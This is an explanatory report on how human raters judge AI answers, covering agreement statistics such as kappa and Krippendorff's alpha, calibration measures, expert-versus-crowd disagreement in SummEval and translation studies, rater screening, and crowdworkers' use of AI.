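# Human judging of AI answers: how ratings of correctness and confidence are collected, and how reliable they are

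## What raters are asked, and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of AI answers, people read what an AI system has written and record a judgement of it. Researchers call these people annotators, labellers, graders or raters; this report uses "rater" for all of them. A rater may have to judge whether an answer is correct, whether the document it cites supports it, or how confident it sounds. Some raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through an online platform, usually without checking what they know about the subject. Others are specialists, such as physicians. Researchers use the raters' labels to estimate how often a system makes mistakes and how well the confidence it expresses matches its accuracy.

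When a question has one short answer, a program can compare the system's reply with a key. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such key, because a summary or a piece of medical advice can be right in many wordings, and one bad phrase can spoil it. Even trivia takes some judgement, since two differently worded replies may mean the same thing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to decide whether answers to trivia questions meant the same as the answers in the key. People also scored the answers to 336 of the questions. The two methods agreed on 97% of these, and the researchers still took the human scores as final.

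Researchers now often use an automated judge, meaning a language model that rates the outputs of AI systems, for most of the rating and use people to check it, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough figures of over $1,000 and days of work for human raters to rate a thousand items, compared with $10 to $50 and hours for an automated judge. The judge still has to be tested, usually by comparing its labels with human ones.

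*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long data-analysis tasks, includes a check of this kind. Its developers asked people to label 450 answers, half of which the automated judge had passed and half of which it had failed, without showing them the judge's verdicts. The labels matched on 419. Of the other 31, the judge had passed 22 that people marked wrong and failed 9 that people marked right, so it seems slightly lenient. That conclusion holds only if the people were right. They probably were, since they could see the correct answers, but raters often don't have that help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects to treating human labels as a gold standard because raters have biases of their own, including deference to authority and a tendency to overlook misinformation. A study's reference labels, against which everything else is scored, may come from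 only one or two people.

### One answer, rated five ways

Suppose a user asks how penicillin came about, and an AI system replies:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London, when he noticed that a mould in one of his dishes had killed the bacteria around it. He alone received the 1945 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the discovery.

All of this is true except the word "alone". Fleming shared the prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who had turned penicillin into a usable drug.

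Suppose an answer describes a discovery correctly but gets a detail about a prize wrong. If raters must label it right or wrong, the strict label is "wrong", but a rater might think the prize detail shouldn't make the answer fail. Unless the written instructions settle the point, two careful raters who know the same facts can give opposite labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, they can compromise, and both might choose a rating near 4. But raters interpret the scale differently, so even if two raters think equally well of the answer, one may give it a 4 and the other a 3.

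Instead of using a scale, researchers can show raters two answers and ask which is better. Raters often agree more on such comparisons than on absolute scores, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, because choosing is easier than grading. For example, a rater might see the Fleming answer next to one that reads "Fleming found it in 1928; he, Florey and Chain shared the Nobel Prize", and pick the better one. This doesn't measure how good either answer is, so the preferred answer may still be bad.

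For a more detailed result, someone can split the answer into separate claims and have the rater label each one. The error rate then depends on how the answer is split. The Fleming answer has perhaps five claims (the year, the hospital, the mould, the prize, and his winning it alone), of which one is wrong, so the error rate is 20%. If "he alone received the prize" counts as a single claim, one of four is wrong, or 25%. If each sentence counts as one claim, one of two is wrong, or 50%.

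Finally, the rater can mark the words that are wrong. This locates the error exactly if the rater highlights only "alone". Another rater might highlight the whole last sentence, and the researcher then has to decide whether the two agreed.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large-scale analysis of how researchers run human evaluations of long generated texts, records which form of rating each study used and whether the study published its full instructions to raters. The instructions may well matter as much as the form of rating. An instruction to fail any answer containing a false statement would have settled the dispute over Fleming.

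### Correct, supported and preferred

An answer is correct if it is true, whatever source it cites, and supported if a particular document backs it, whether or not that document is true. Suppose an answer says that Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital and won the Nobel Prize alone, and it cites a school website that says he won alone but doesn't mention the hospital. The claim that he won alone is supported but false, because he shared the prize. The claim about the hospital is correct but unsupported. A rater who has only the website can judge support, but must rely on memory to judge correctness.

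Preference is a separate judgement. The Fleming answer tells the story of the mould, so a rater may prefer it to the accurate answer and never notice the word "alone". Some researchers use "hallucination" for a false statement by an AI system and others for an unsupported one, so hallucination rates from two studies may measure different things.

Judging whether a source supports a claim also involves borderline cases, where the claim goes slightly further than the source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled claims from AI search tools as supported or unsupported, and the researchers compared automated judges with each person. One judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the first person on 94.1% of 101 claims and with the second on 82.4% of 102. It flagged 12 claims that the second person accepted, and the researchers think it applied a stricter rule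 against overstatement in borderline cases. A study that used only one of these people would have reported a rather different result for the judge, though some of the gap may come from the claims themselves, since the two people labelled different ones.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do depends on the number of labels and how often each is used. Artstein and Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who label at random will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. If there are two labels and each person gives the same one to a random 95% of the items, they will agree on 90.5% on average.

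Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement. Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. The numerator, Aₒ − Aₑ, is how far agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator, 1 − Aₑ, is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

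In a hypothetical example, two raters check the same 100 answers. Both mark the same 2 as errors and pass the same 82. They disagree on the other 16, with each rater flagging 8 that the other passes. The observed agreement, Aₒ, is therefore 0.84. Each rater flags 10 answers and passes 90, so the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

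Cohen's formula covers two raters. Fleiss' kappa also works for larger groups, because it scores each answer by the share of pairs of raters who agree on it. If three raters split two against one, one pair out of three agrees, and the answer scores 1/3. Aₒ is the average of these scores over all the answers. To get Aₑ, the researcher pools all the raters' labels, squares each label's share of the pool and adds the squares. Kappa is then calculated from Aₒ and Aₑ with the same fraction as before. Artstein and Poesio explain that the pooling makes Fleiss' kappa an extension of an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not of Cohen's kappa. The two raters above flagged equally often, so pooling does not change Aₑ, and Fleiss' kappa is also 0.11.

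Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. For nominal labels, meaning categories with no order among them, and two raters who have both labelled everything, this works out as:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × (number of mismatched answers) / Σ n(c) × n(k)

The total number of labels is n, which is twice the number of answers. The count n(c) is the number of times the two raters together used label c, and the sum runs over every pair of different labels c and k. In the example, the raters produced 200 labels, 20 of them "error" and 180 "pass", with 16 mismatches. Alpha is therefore 1 − 199 × 16 / (20 × 180), or about 0.12. This is slightly higher than kappa because alpha corrects for small samples.

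Alpha's advantage is that it works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and on an ordered scale can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. The result depends on which version is used. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates alpha for one set of ratings by four observers and gets 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

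### Why rare errors pull the figures down

The drop from 84% agreement to 0.11 after correcting for chance depends on how common errors are. Suppose the two raters still split on 16 answers, but both flagged 42 and both passed the other 42.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark an error | 2 | 42 |
| Both raters pass the answer | 82 | 42 |
| Only one rater marks an error | 16 | 16 |
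| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |

When errors are rare, two raters who each flagged 10 of 100 answers at random would agree on 82 of them on average, both flagging 1 and both passing 81. The actual raters agreed on 84, both flagging 2 and both passing 82, so they beat chance by 2 answers out of a possible 18. When errors are common, random flagging would produce only 50 matches on average, and the raters' 84 matches beat that by 34 out of a possible 50.

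Artstein and Poesio derive a formula that shows the cause more clearly. If the two raters flag equally often, kappa is the share of the first rater's flagged answers that the second also flagged, minus the share of the first rater's passed answers that the second flagged. With rare errors that is 2/10 − 8/90, or 0.11. With common errors it is 42/50 − 8/50, or 0.68. When errors are rare, kappa depends mainly on whether the raters find the same errors, and the 82 shared passes have very little effect.

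The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) used gradings by two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. On the left eyes of 60 dogs, they agreed 88% of the time, nearly always on "yes", but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the numbers so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Ratings of AI answers can be lopsided too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, a medical study by Cecil and Freedman (2026), raters agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was about 0.15.

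Researchers differ on whether the low figure reveals a real weakness or is an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside alpha and kappa to separate real inconsistency from the effect of lopsided data, because one dominant label can depress the coefficients even when judges nearly always match. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. Raters who passed everything without reading it would also agree with each other, so agreement on the common label is weak evidence that raters can tell the labels apart.

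For error-finding in AI answers, Artstein and Poesio's position seems stronger. Assuming the raters are right wherever they agree on the 100 answers, the system made 2 errors if all 16 disputed flags are false alarms and 18 if all are real. That is a ninefold range in a study presumably meant to measure the error rate. When errors are common, the same 16 disagreements leave a range of 42 to 58, which most people could accept. In all of these cases, the average rater still labelled 92 of the 100 answers correctly. The low kappa is therefore compatible with mostly correct labels, but it is a sign that the labels are unreliable for errors specifically.

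A simple way to report both facts is to compute agreement separately for each label. Kowalska and colleagues double the number of cases that both examiners rated "yes", divide by the total number of "yes" ratings from both examiners, and then do the same for "no". Agreement is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no" in their left-eye data, and 91% for passes and 20% for errors in the example with rare errors. They also discuss an adjusted kappa, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1 and ignores how common each label is. It would be 0.68 in both columns of the table, so it would hide the difference that matters here. They recommend reporting it alongside Cohen's kappa, not in place of it.

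### "Substantial" agreement

Papers often translate these numbers into words. On the best-known scale in medicine, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, kappas between 0.4 and 0.6 are "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 are "substantial". Many computational linguists instead follow a convention from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, which treats anything above 0.8 as good and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as allowing only tentative conclusions. A value of 0.68 is therefore substantial on the first scale but just high enough for tentative conclusions on the second. Artstein and Poesio, who describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art", report that Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

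Nobody based these cut-offs on how much harm a wrong label does, which would be more useful to know. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so a fixed cut-off favours researchers who happen to draw a balanced sample. The audit sample in *LongDS-Bench* was half passes and half fails by design, and its counts give a kappa of 0.86 between judge and people. If the same judge, making errors at the same rates, had rated a batch in which 95% of the answers were right, percentage agreement would have risen from 93% to about 96%, but kappa would have fallen to about 0.65, a whole grade lower.

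### Raters who agree and are wrong

Reliability is how consistent ratings stay when the raters or the occasion change. Validity is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. All the coefficients above measure reliability.

If two raters disagree about whether a plain factual claim is true, one of them is wrong, so 16 disagreements in 100 claims mean that the raters made at least 8 mistakes each on average. High agreement, however, doesn't limit how many mistakes they made. Suppose three raters check ten AI answers, five of which contain an error. All three catch the four glaring errors but miss the fifth, which is that Fleming won the Nobel Prize for penicillin alone. They remember him as the winner and have never heard of Florey and Chain, who shared the prize. Percentage agreement is 100%, and kappa and alpha are both 1, but the study reports an error rate of 40% when the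 true rate is 50%. If these ratings become the reference labels, an automated judge that catches the Fleming error is marked wrong.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found something similar among language models. The models had to say why a pupil had gone wrong in a maths tutoring session, choosing from five kinds of difficulty and a "not applicable" label for unclear cases. Three models from different companies agreed well with each other, with kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with the human reference labels was only 0.524 to 0.597. The models all tended to see a gap in the pupil's understanding where the human raters saw something else. Taking the models' consensus as proof would apparently have been a mistake, though the human labels leave some doubt. The two people who made them had at first disagreed on 29 of the 100 items, for a kappa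 of 0.588, and then settled those items by discussion, which researchers call adjudication. (Their 71% agreement produced a far higher kappa than the 84% in the worked example because they had six labels to choose from and used them all.) The study therefore establishes that the models share a view which these two people reject, but it is less conclusive about who is right on a given pupil.

The same difficulty affects the checking of automated judges. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how AI models respond when a user disputes what they have said. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of those. On the question of what became of the disputed claim, the automated judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the two experts' kappa was 0.54. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself, which is plausible.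 The similarity of the two kappas does not show that the judge is as accurate as an expert, because two raters can each reach 0.5 with a third person while making quite different mistakes.

Researchers can guard against misleadingly high agreement by following Krippendorff's conditions, which Artstein and Poesio summarise. There must be three or more raters, chosen by stated criteria, and they must work independently from instructions fixed in advance. Raters will agree more if they discuss the hard cases before labelling, or if they are old colleagues who know what the study is for. Their agreement is then poor evidence that anyone else would reach the same labels from the same instructions.

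### Measuring confidence

Raters also judge confidence, and two measures of it are easily confused. Expressed confidence is how certain an answer's wording sounds. Perceived correctness is the reader's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The wording of the Fleming answer sounds completely certain, but a historian of medicine would put its chance of being fully correct at about zero.

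Once a researcher has a probability for each answer, whether from a reader or from the AI system, there are two properties to check. Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of the answers that get 90%, about 90% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into M bins of equal width by confidence and compute:

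ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the number of answers, and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. The other two terms are the bin's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 0. Here are ten answers from an imaginary reader, grouped into five bins, each 20 percentage points wide. Two of the bins are empty.

| Reader's estimate | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
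|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.20. The formula ignores the direction of each error, so the reader's overconfidence at high estimates and underconfidence at low ones add up instead of cancelling. The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With all ten in one bin, the average estimate is 0.72 and the share of right answers is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.12.

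For discrimination Steyvers and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC). Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence:

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Cᵢ is the confidence in a right answer, Cⱼ is the confidence in a wrong answer, and I is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The imaginary reader has 6 right and 4 wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 8 pairs, higher for the wrong answer in 7, and equal in 9. The formula as written counts a tie as 0, which gives 0.33. The usual convention counts a tie as one half, which gives an AUC of 0.52, so the reader can hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

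Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A reader who says 60% for all ten of these answers has a perfect ECE of 0 but no discrimination. A reader who says 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one has a perfect AUC but an ECE of 0.37.

Both measures also assume that the reference labels are correct. In the table above, if the raters who supply those labels all mistakenly mark as correct one of the two wrong answers that the reader rated at 0.9, the share right in that row rises to 0.80, and the reader's calibration error drops from 0.20 to 0.10.

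## Crowdworkers and experts rating the same summaries

Most studies take their reference labels from a single panel, so nobody can tell how much the results would change with different raters. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked both crowdworkers and experts to rate the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries, and published every rater's scores. Raters within each panel agreed reasonably well, but the two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

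### How the two panels worked

Sixteen summarisation systems, now outdated, each summarised the same 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organised text, and fluency is how well each sentence reads on its own. Relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content. Consistency is whether the article supports every claim in the summary, regardless of whether the claim is true, with a penalty for hallucinated facts.

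The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They had to live in the United States, Britain or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. They earned about $12 an hour. The three experts had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both panels got the same instructions and saw each article alongside a group of five summaries in random order.

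The experts then did a second round. When two experts' scores were more than 2 points apart, the outlier had to look again if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If there was no clear outlier, all three looked again. They could see each other's first-round scores. Fabbri and colleagues knew that this might pull the scores towards the average, and told the experts to stay critical. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, reached 0.49, slightly higher than the experts in their first round.

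Later researchers have mostly used the expert scores. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes an automatic measure of summary quality, defends this choice by pointing to the experts' improved agreement after the second round. This is a weak reason, since the experts had by then seen each other's scores. A better reason comes from looking at what the panels did with particular summaries. Fabbri and colleagues print three about a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace:

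| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Garbled: the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive: "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts marked the garbled summary down for its facts and the repetitive one for its prose, which seems right. The crowdworkers gave the garbled summary a higher consistency score than the repetitive one. But Fabbri and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how often the experts judged better than the crowdworkers.

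### Reliability from single raters

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed these ratings by comparing the panels' averages using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when there is no such relationship. The correlation between the expert and crowd averages was 0.072 for relevance, 0.052 for fluency and 0.040 for coherence. It was lowest, at 0.006, for consistency, the quality most related to factual error.

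The obvious suspicion is that the crowdworkers were clicking at random. If so, their average would be unreliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula can check this. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of two parts: a shared part, which any rater of the same kind would give, and an individual error that has nothing to do with anyone else's error. Set the total variance of one rater's scores to 1. The correlation between two single raters, R₁, is then the share of the variance that comes from the shared part, and the errors supply the remaining 1 − R₁. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone but divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is the shared variance over the total:

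Rₖ = R₁ / (R₁ + (1 − R₁) / k) = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

For coherence, R₁ is 0.493 among the crowdworkers. The reliability of five of them is 5 × 0.493 / (1 + 4 × 0.493), or 0.83. In other words, if five more crowdworkers of the same kind rated the same summaries, their averages should correlate with the existing ones at about 0.83. The other figures follow in the same way from the single-rater values that Narayanan publishes:

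| Quality | One expert | Three experts | One crowdworker | Five crowdworkers | Correlation between panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.072 |

Some of the crowd's reliability is due to its size. Three crowdworkers would reach only about 0.75 on coherence, slightly below the three experts. But the experts' figures are probably too high, because the formula requires independent errors and the experts had seen each other's scores. Using their first-round alpha of 0.41 as a rough substitute for R₁ gives 0.68 for three experts.

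Either way, noise can't explain the gap. Dividing the correlation between two panels by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what it would be without individual raters' errors. With this correction, the largest of the four correlations, 0.072 for relevance, rises only to about 0.09.

The formula doesn't test validity, though. If all five crowdworkers reward the same irrelevant feature, the effect on their ratings goes into the shared part and counts as reliability.

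### Differences between systems and between articles

To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that goes with a particular grouping:

η² = Σ n(g) × (mean of group g − overall mean)² / Σ (score − overall mean)²

The numerator sums over the groups, where n(g) is the number of summaries in group g, and the denominator sums over all 1,600 summaries. When the summaries are grouped by system, η² measures how far the scores separate the 16 systems. Some separation arises by chance, and Narayanan estimated how much by shuffling the labels 2,000 times. This gave an η² of about 0.009 for systems and 0.062 for articles.

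The system that produced a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is no more than chance. The article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, well above chance. Crowdworkers therefore did respond to something about the article, which all 16 of its summaries share, but their scores are useless for ranking the systems, which is the benchmark's purpose.

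The scores for different systems also provide some evidence that the experts judged consistency more accurately. Some of the 16 systems only copy sentences from the article, so their summaries are unlikely to contradict it. The experts gave three of these systems average consistency scores of 4.97 to 4.99, and gave 3.27 to one of the systems that write their own sentences. Raters who were judging factual support should find a gap like that, but the crowdworkers' scores did not differ detectably between any of the systems.

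The source article accounts for only 13% of the variation in the crowd's average coherence scores, and the system for less than 1%. About 83% of the variation is reproducible, according to the Spearman–Brown figure, so roughly 70% reflects agreement among crowdworkers about individual summaries that neither the article nor the system explains. The published numbers seem to support a weaker claim than Narayanan's statement that crowd ratings vary mainly by source article.

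One possible explanation for this strange result is a clerical error. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their scores would still depend on the article, but the scores would not depend on which system wrote the summary or correlate with the experts' scores. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Narayanan's checks, which count the ratings and recompute alpha, would give the same results either way. Having new crowdworkers rate a few dozen of the summaries would probably settle the question.

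Fabbri and colleagues suggested instead that the crowdworkers formed one overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. There is some sign of this, since the crowd's scores for different qualities correlate at 0.54 on average, against 0.44 for the experts. But if this were the main cause, the crowd's overall impression should at least resemble the experts' overall score, and that correlation is only 0.068. The crowdworkers weren't simply rewarding longer summaries either, since their scores correlate with length at between −0.006 and 0.087.

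The remaining possible explanations are differences in who the raters were and how they worked. The clearest difference in procedure is that the experts had a second round to review the most contested scores, though it's hard to see how that alone could eliminate a strong correlation. Narayanan doesn't claim to have found the cause, and warns against treating the result as proof that crowdworkers do poor work.

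### The same judge against each panel

Narayanan also had six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models, score all the summaries. The largest model's scores correlate with the expert averages at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and with the crowd averages at 0.03 to 0.07. A researcher with only one group's ratings would therefore consider the model a fairly good judge or an unusable one, depending on which group it was.

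Making the model judge 64 times larger raises its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeds 0.053. The three experts' scores predict the crowd's scores no better than the model's do. The model still falls short of a human expert, since one expert's scores correlate at 0.76 with the average of the other two, though the second round inflates that number.

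Judges and crowds sometimes agree more closely than this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants leave people in control of their own decisions, compared its judge, OpenAI's o3, with 468 workers recruited through Prolific. The judge agreed with the workers' average score at an alpha of 0.58, whereas each worker agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The researchers did not treat the workers' scores as the truth, and when they reviewed the disagreements, they tended to side with the judge.

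Narayanan looked at 13 resources for testing judges and found that only *SummEval* allows two panels' ratings to be compared item by item. Most of the others have only one identifiable panel or merge everyone's ratings into one label. It's therefore unclear whether the disagreement between panels in *SummEval* is typical.

### Professional translators change the rankings

Crowdworkers and experts have also been compared in machine translation, though mostly at the level of whole systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. They used 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, with ten versions of each, including some by human translators. Six professional translators per language pair marked every error and judged its severity. A major error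 usually carried a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point. A separate group of professionals scored each passage from 0 to 6, and crowdworkers used the same scale.

Both professional groups ranked the human translations highest in both language pairs. One of the German human translations, a deliberately free paraphrase, had come last out of ten in the competition's official ratings. For Chinese to English, the official ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the ranking from error marking.

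Because the crowdworkers and one of the professional groups used the same scale, the scale can't explain the differences between their ratings. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system called THUNLP first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, and THUNLP seventh. The crowdworkers barely distinguished the ten versions, giving them average ratings between 4.83 and 5.11. They also gave only one rating per passage, compared with three from the professionals, which makes their ranking less stable.

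For English to German, however, the crowd's ranking of the ten versions has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error-marking order, calculated from the published ranks, compared with 0.32 for Chinese to English. The official English-to-German ratings, which came from a mixture of researchers and translators, had a correlation of only 0.43. People with more relevant expertise did worse than crowdworkers here, most likely because of how the competition collected its ratings. On average, fewer than half of the passages had a usable rating, and the rated documents differed between systems.

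Freitag and colleagues have a stronger case for trusting their experts than *SummEval* does, because two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, ranked the systems almost identically. But the two groups' scores for individual passages correlated at only about 0.5, so they agreed much more on which systems were better than on the quality of any one translation.

The quality of the systems being rated also matters. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd rating of translations used older, weaker systems. Crowdworkers may be able to recognize a gibberish translation, but as the output improves, the remaining mistakes are probably the ones they miss.

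### Screening crowdworkers

Many researchers try to solve the problem by testing crowdworkers first and keeping the good ones. The most convincing tests use planted mistakes, because the right answer is then known. *LongEval* (2023) asked raters to spot errors inserted into summaries. MTurk workers with good approval ratings and Amazon's "Master's" qualification were right only 62% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and agreement between them was low (kappa of 0.15). Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time and agreed with each other much more (kappa of 0.71).

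Screened crowdworkers can agree closely with an expert. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, recruited eight people on Prolific and kept the six who passed a 50-item test. An expert who hadn't seen their labels relabelled 120 comments and matched the crowdworkers' majority label on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). When the crowdworkers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96.3% of the time.

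In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 students and crowdworkers whether "they" in Reddit comments meant several people, one specific person or an unspecified one. The best rater matched the expert key 95.7% of the time, but the better half of the raters averaged only 78.5%. Finding the best raters is worthwhile if it doesn't require an expert key for the whole dataset.

It's much easier to select raters who agree with each other than raters who are right. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave 200 experienced MTurk workers a test of summary rating, followed by about an hour of further rating. Sixty-two failed a simple attention check, and only 12 passed both stages. On a new task, eight of those 12 reached an alpha of 0.53, a great success by the usual standards, compared with 0.08 for workers who hadn't gone through the selection. But when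 the researchers compared the selected workers with experts on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. With an interval that wide, the selected workers may still be quite good, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that they are.

A study that drops raters for disagreeing with the majority has the same problem, but worse. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) excludes raters whose scores correlate below 0.60 with those of the other raters. In *SummEval*, a crowdworker's scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers would therefore have passed on average, even though their scores had nothing in common with the experts', and a lone expert among them would have been excluded.

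Even a good qualification test may not be enough when the task is hard. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had qualified Prolific workers highlight and categorize errors in AI-written texts such as weather forecasts and phone descriptions. The researchers checked 108 of the highlights and judged 49 correct. Another 17 had the wrong category and 4 were partly right, so about two-thirds picked out a real problem, but 31 were simply wrong.

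Expertise may also be a particular way of reading that a short test can't teach. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers rated emotional support messages as more empathic than trained experts did. The median weighted kappa between the groups, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily than small ones, was 0.33. Screening seems to work best for narrow questions with checkable answers, where it makes sense to select raters by their accuracy on known items.

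### Crowdworkers' own use of AI

A more recent problem is that the "human" rating may come from a chatbot. This can't explain the crowd scores in *SummEval*, which date from before ChatGPT, but it affects anyone who collects ratings now. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people each on Prolific and MTurk. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the MTurk participants of using AI.

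These are estimates, since Xu and Malkin could not know for certain who had used AI, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be an accident. Everyone in the survey had an approval rate above 98%, slightly higher than the 97% *SummEval* required, so a good approval record evidently no longer protects against AI use.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdworkers to collect written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen responses they believed were AI-written. The signs they relied on most were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor clue, however. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

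Precautions against crowdworkers using AI have had mixed results. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found in field experiments that asking people not to use AI and adding technical hurdles both reduced AI use, but it remained common. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid AI, though only four people were suspected in the group without the request. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, with answers such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence.

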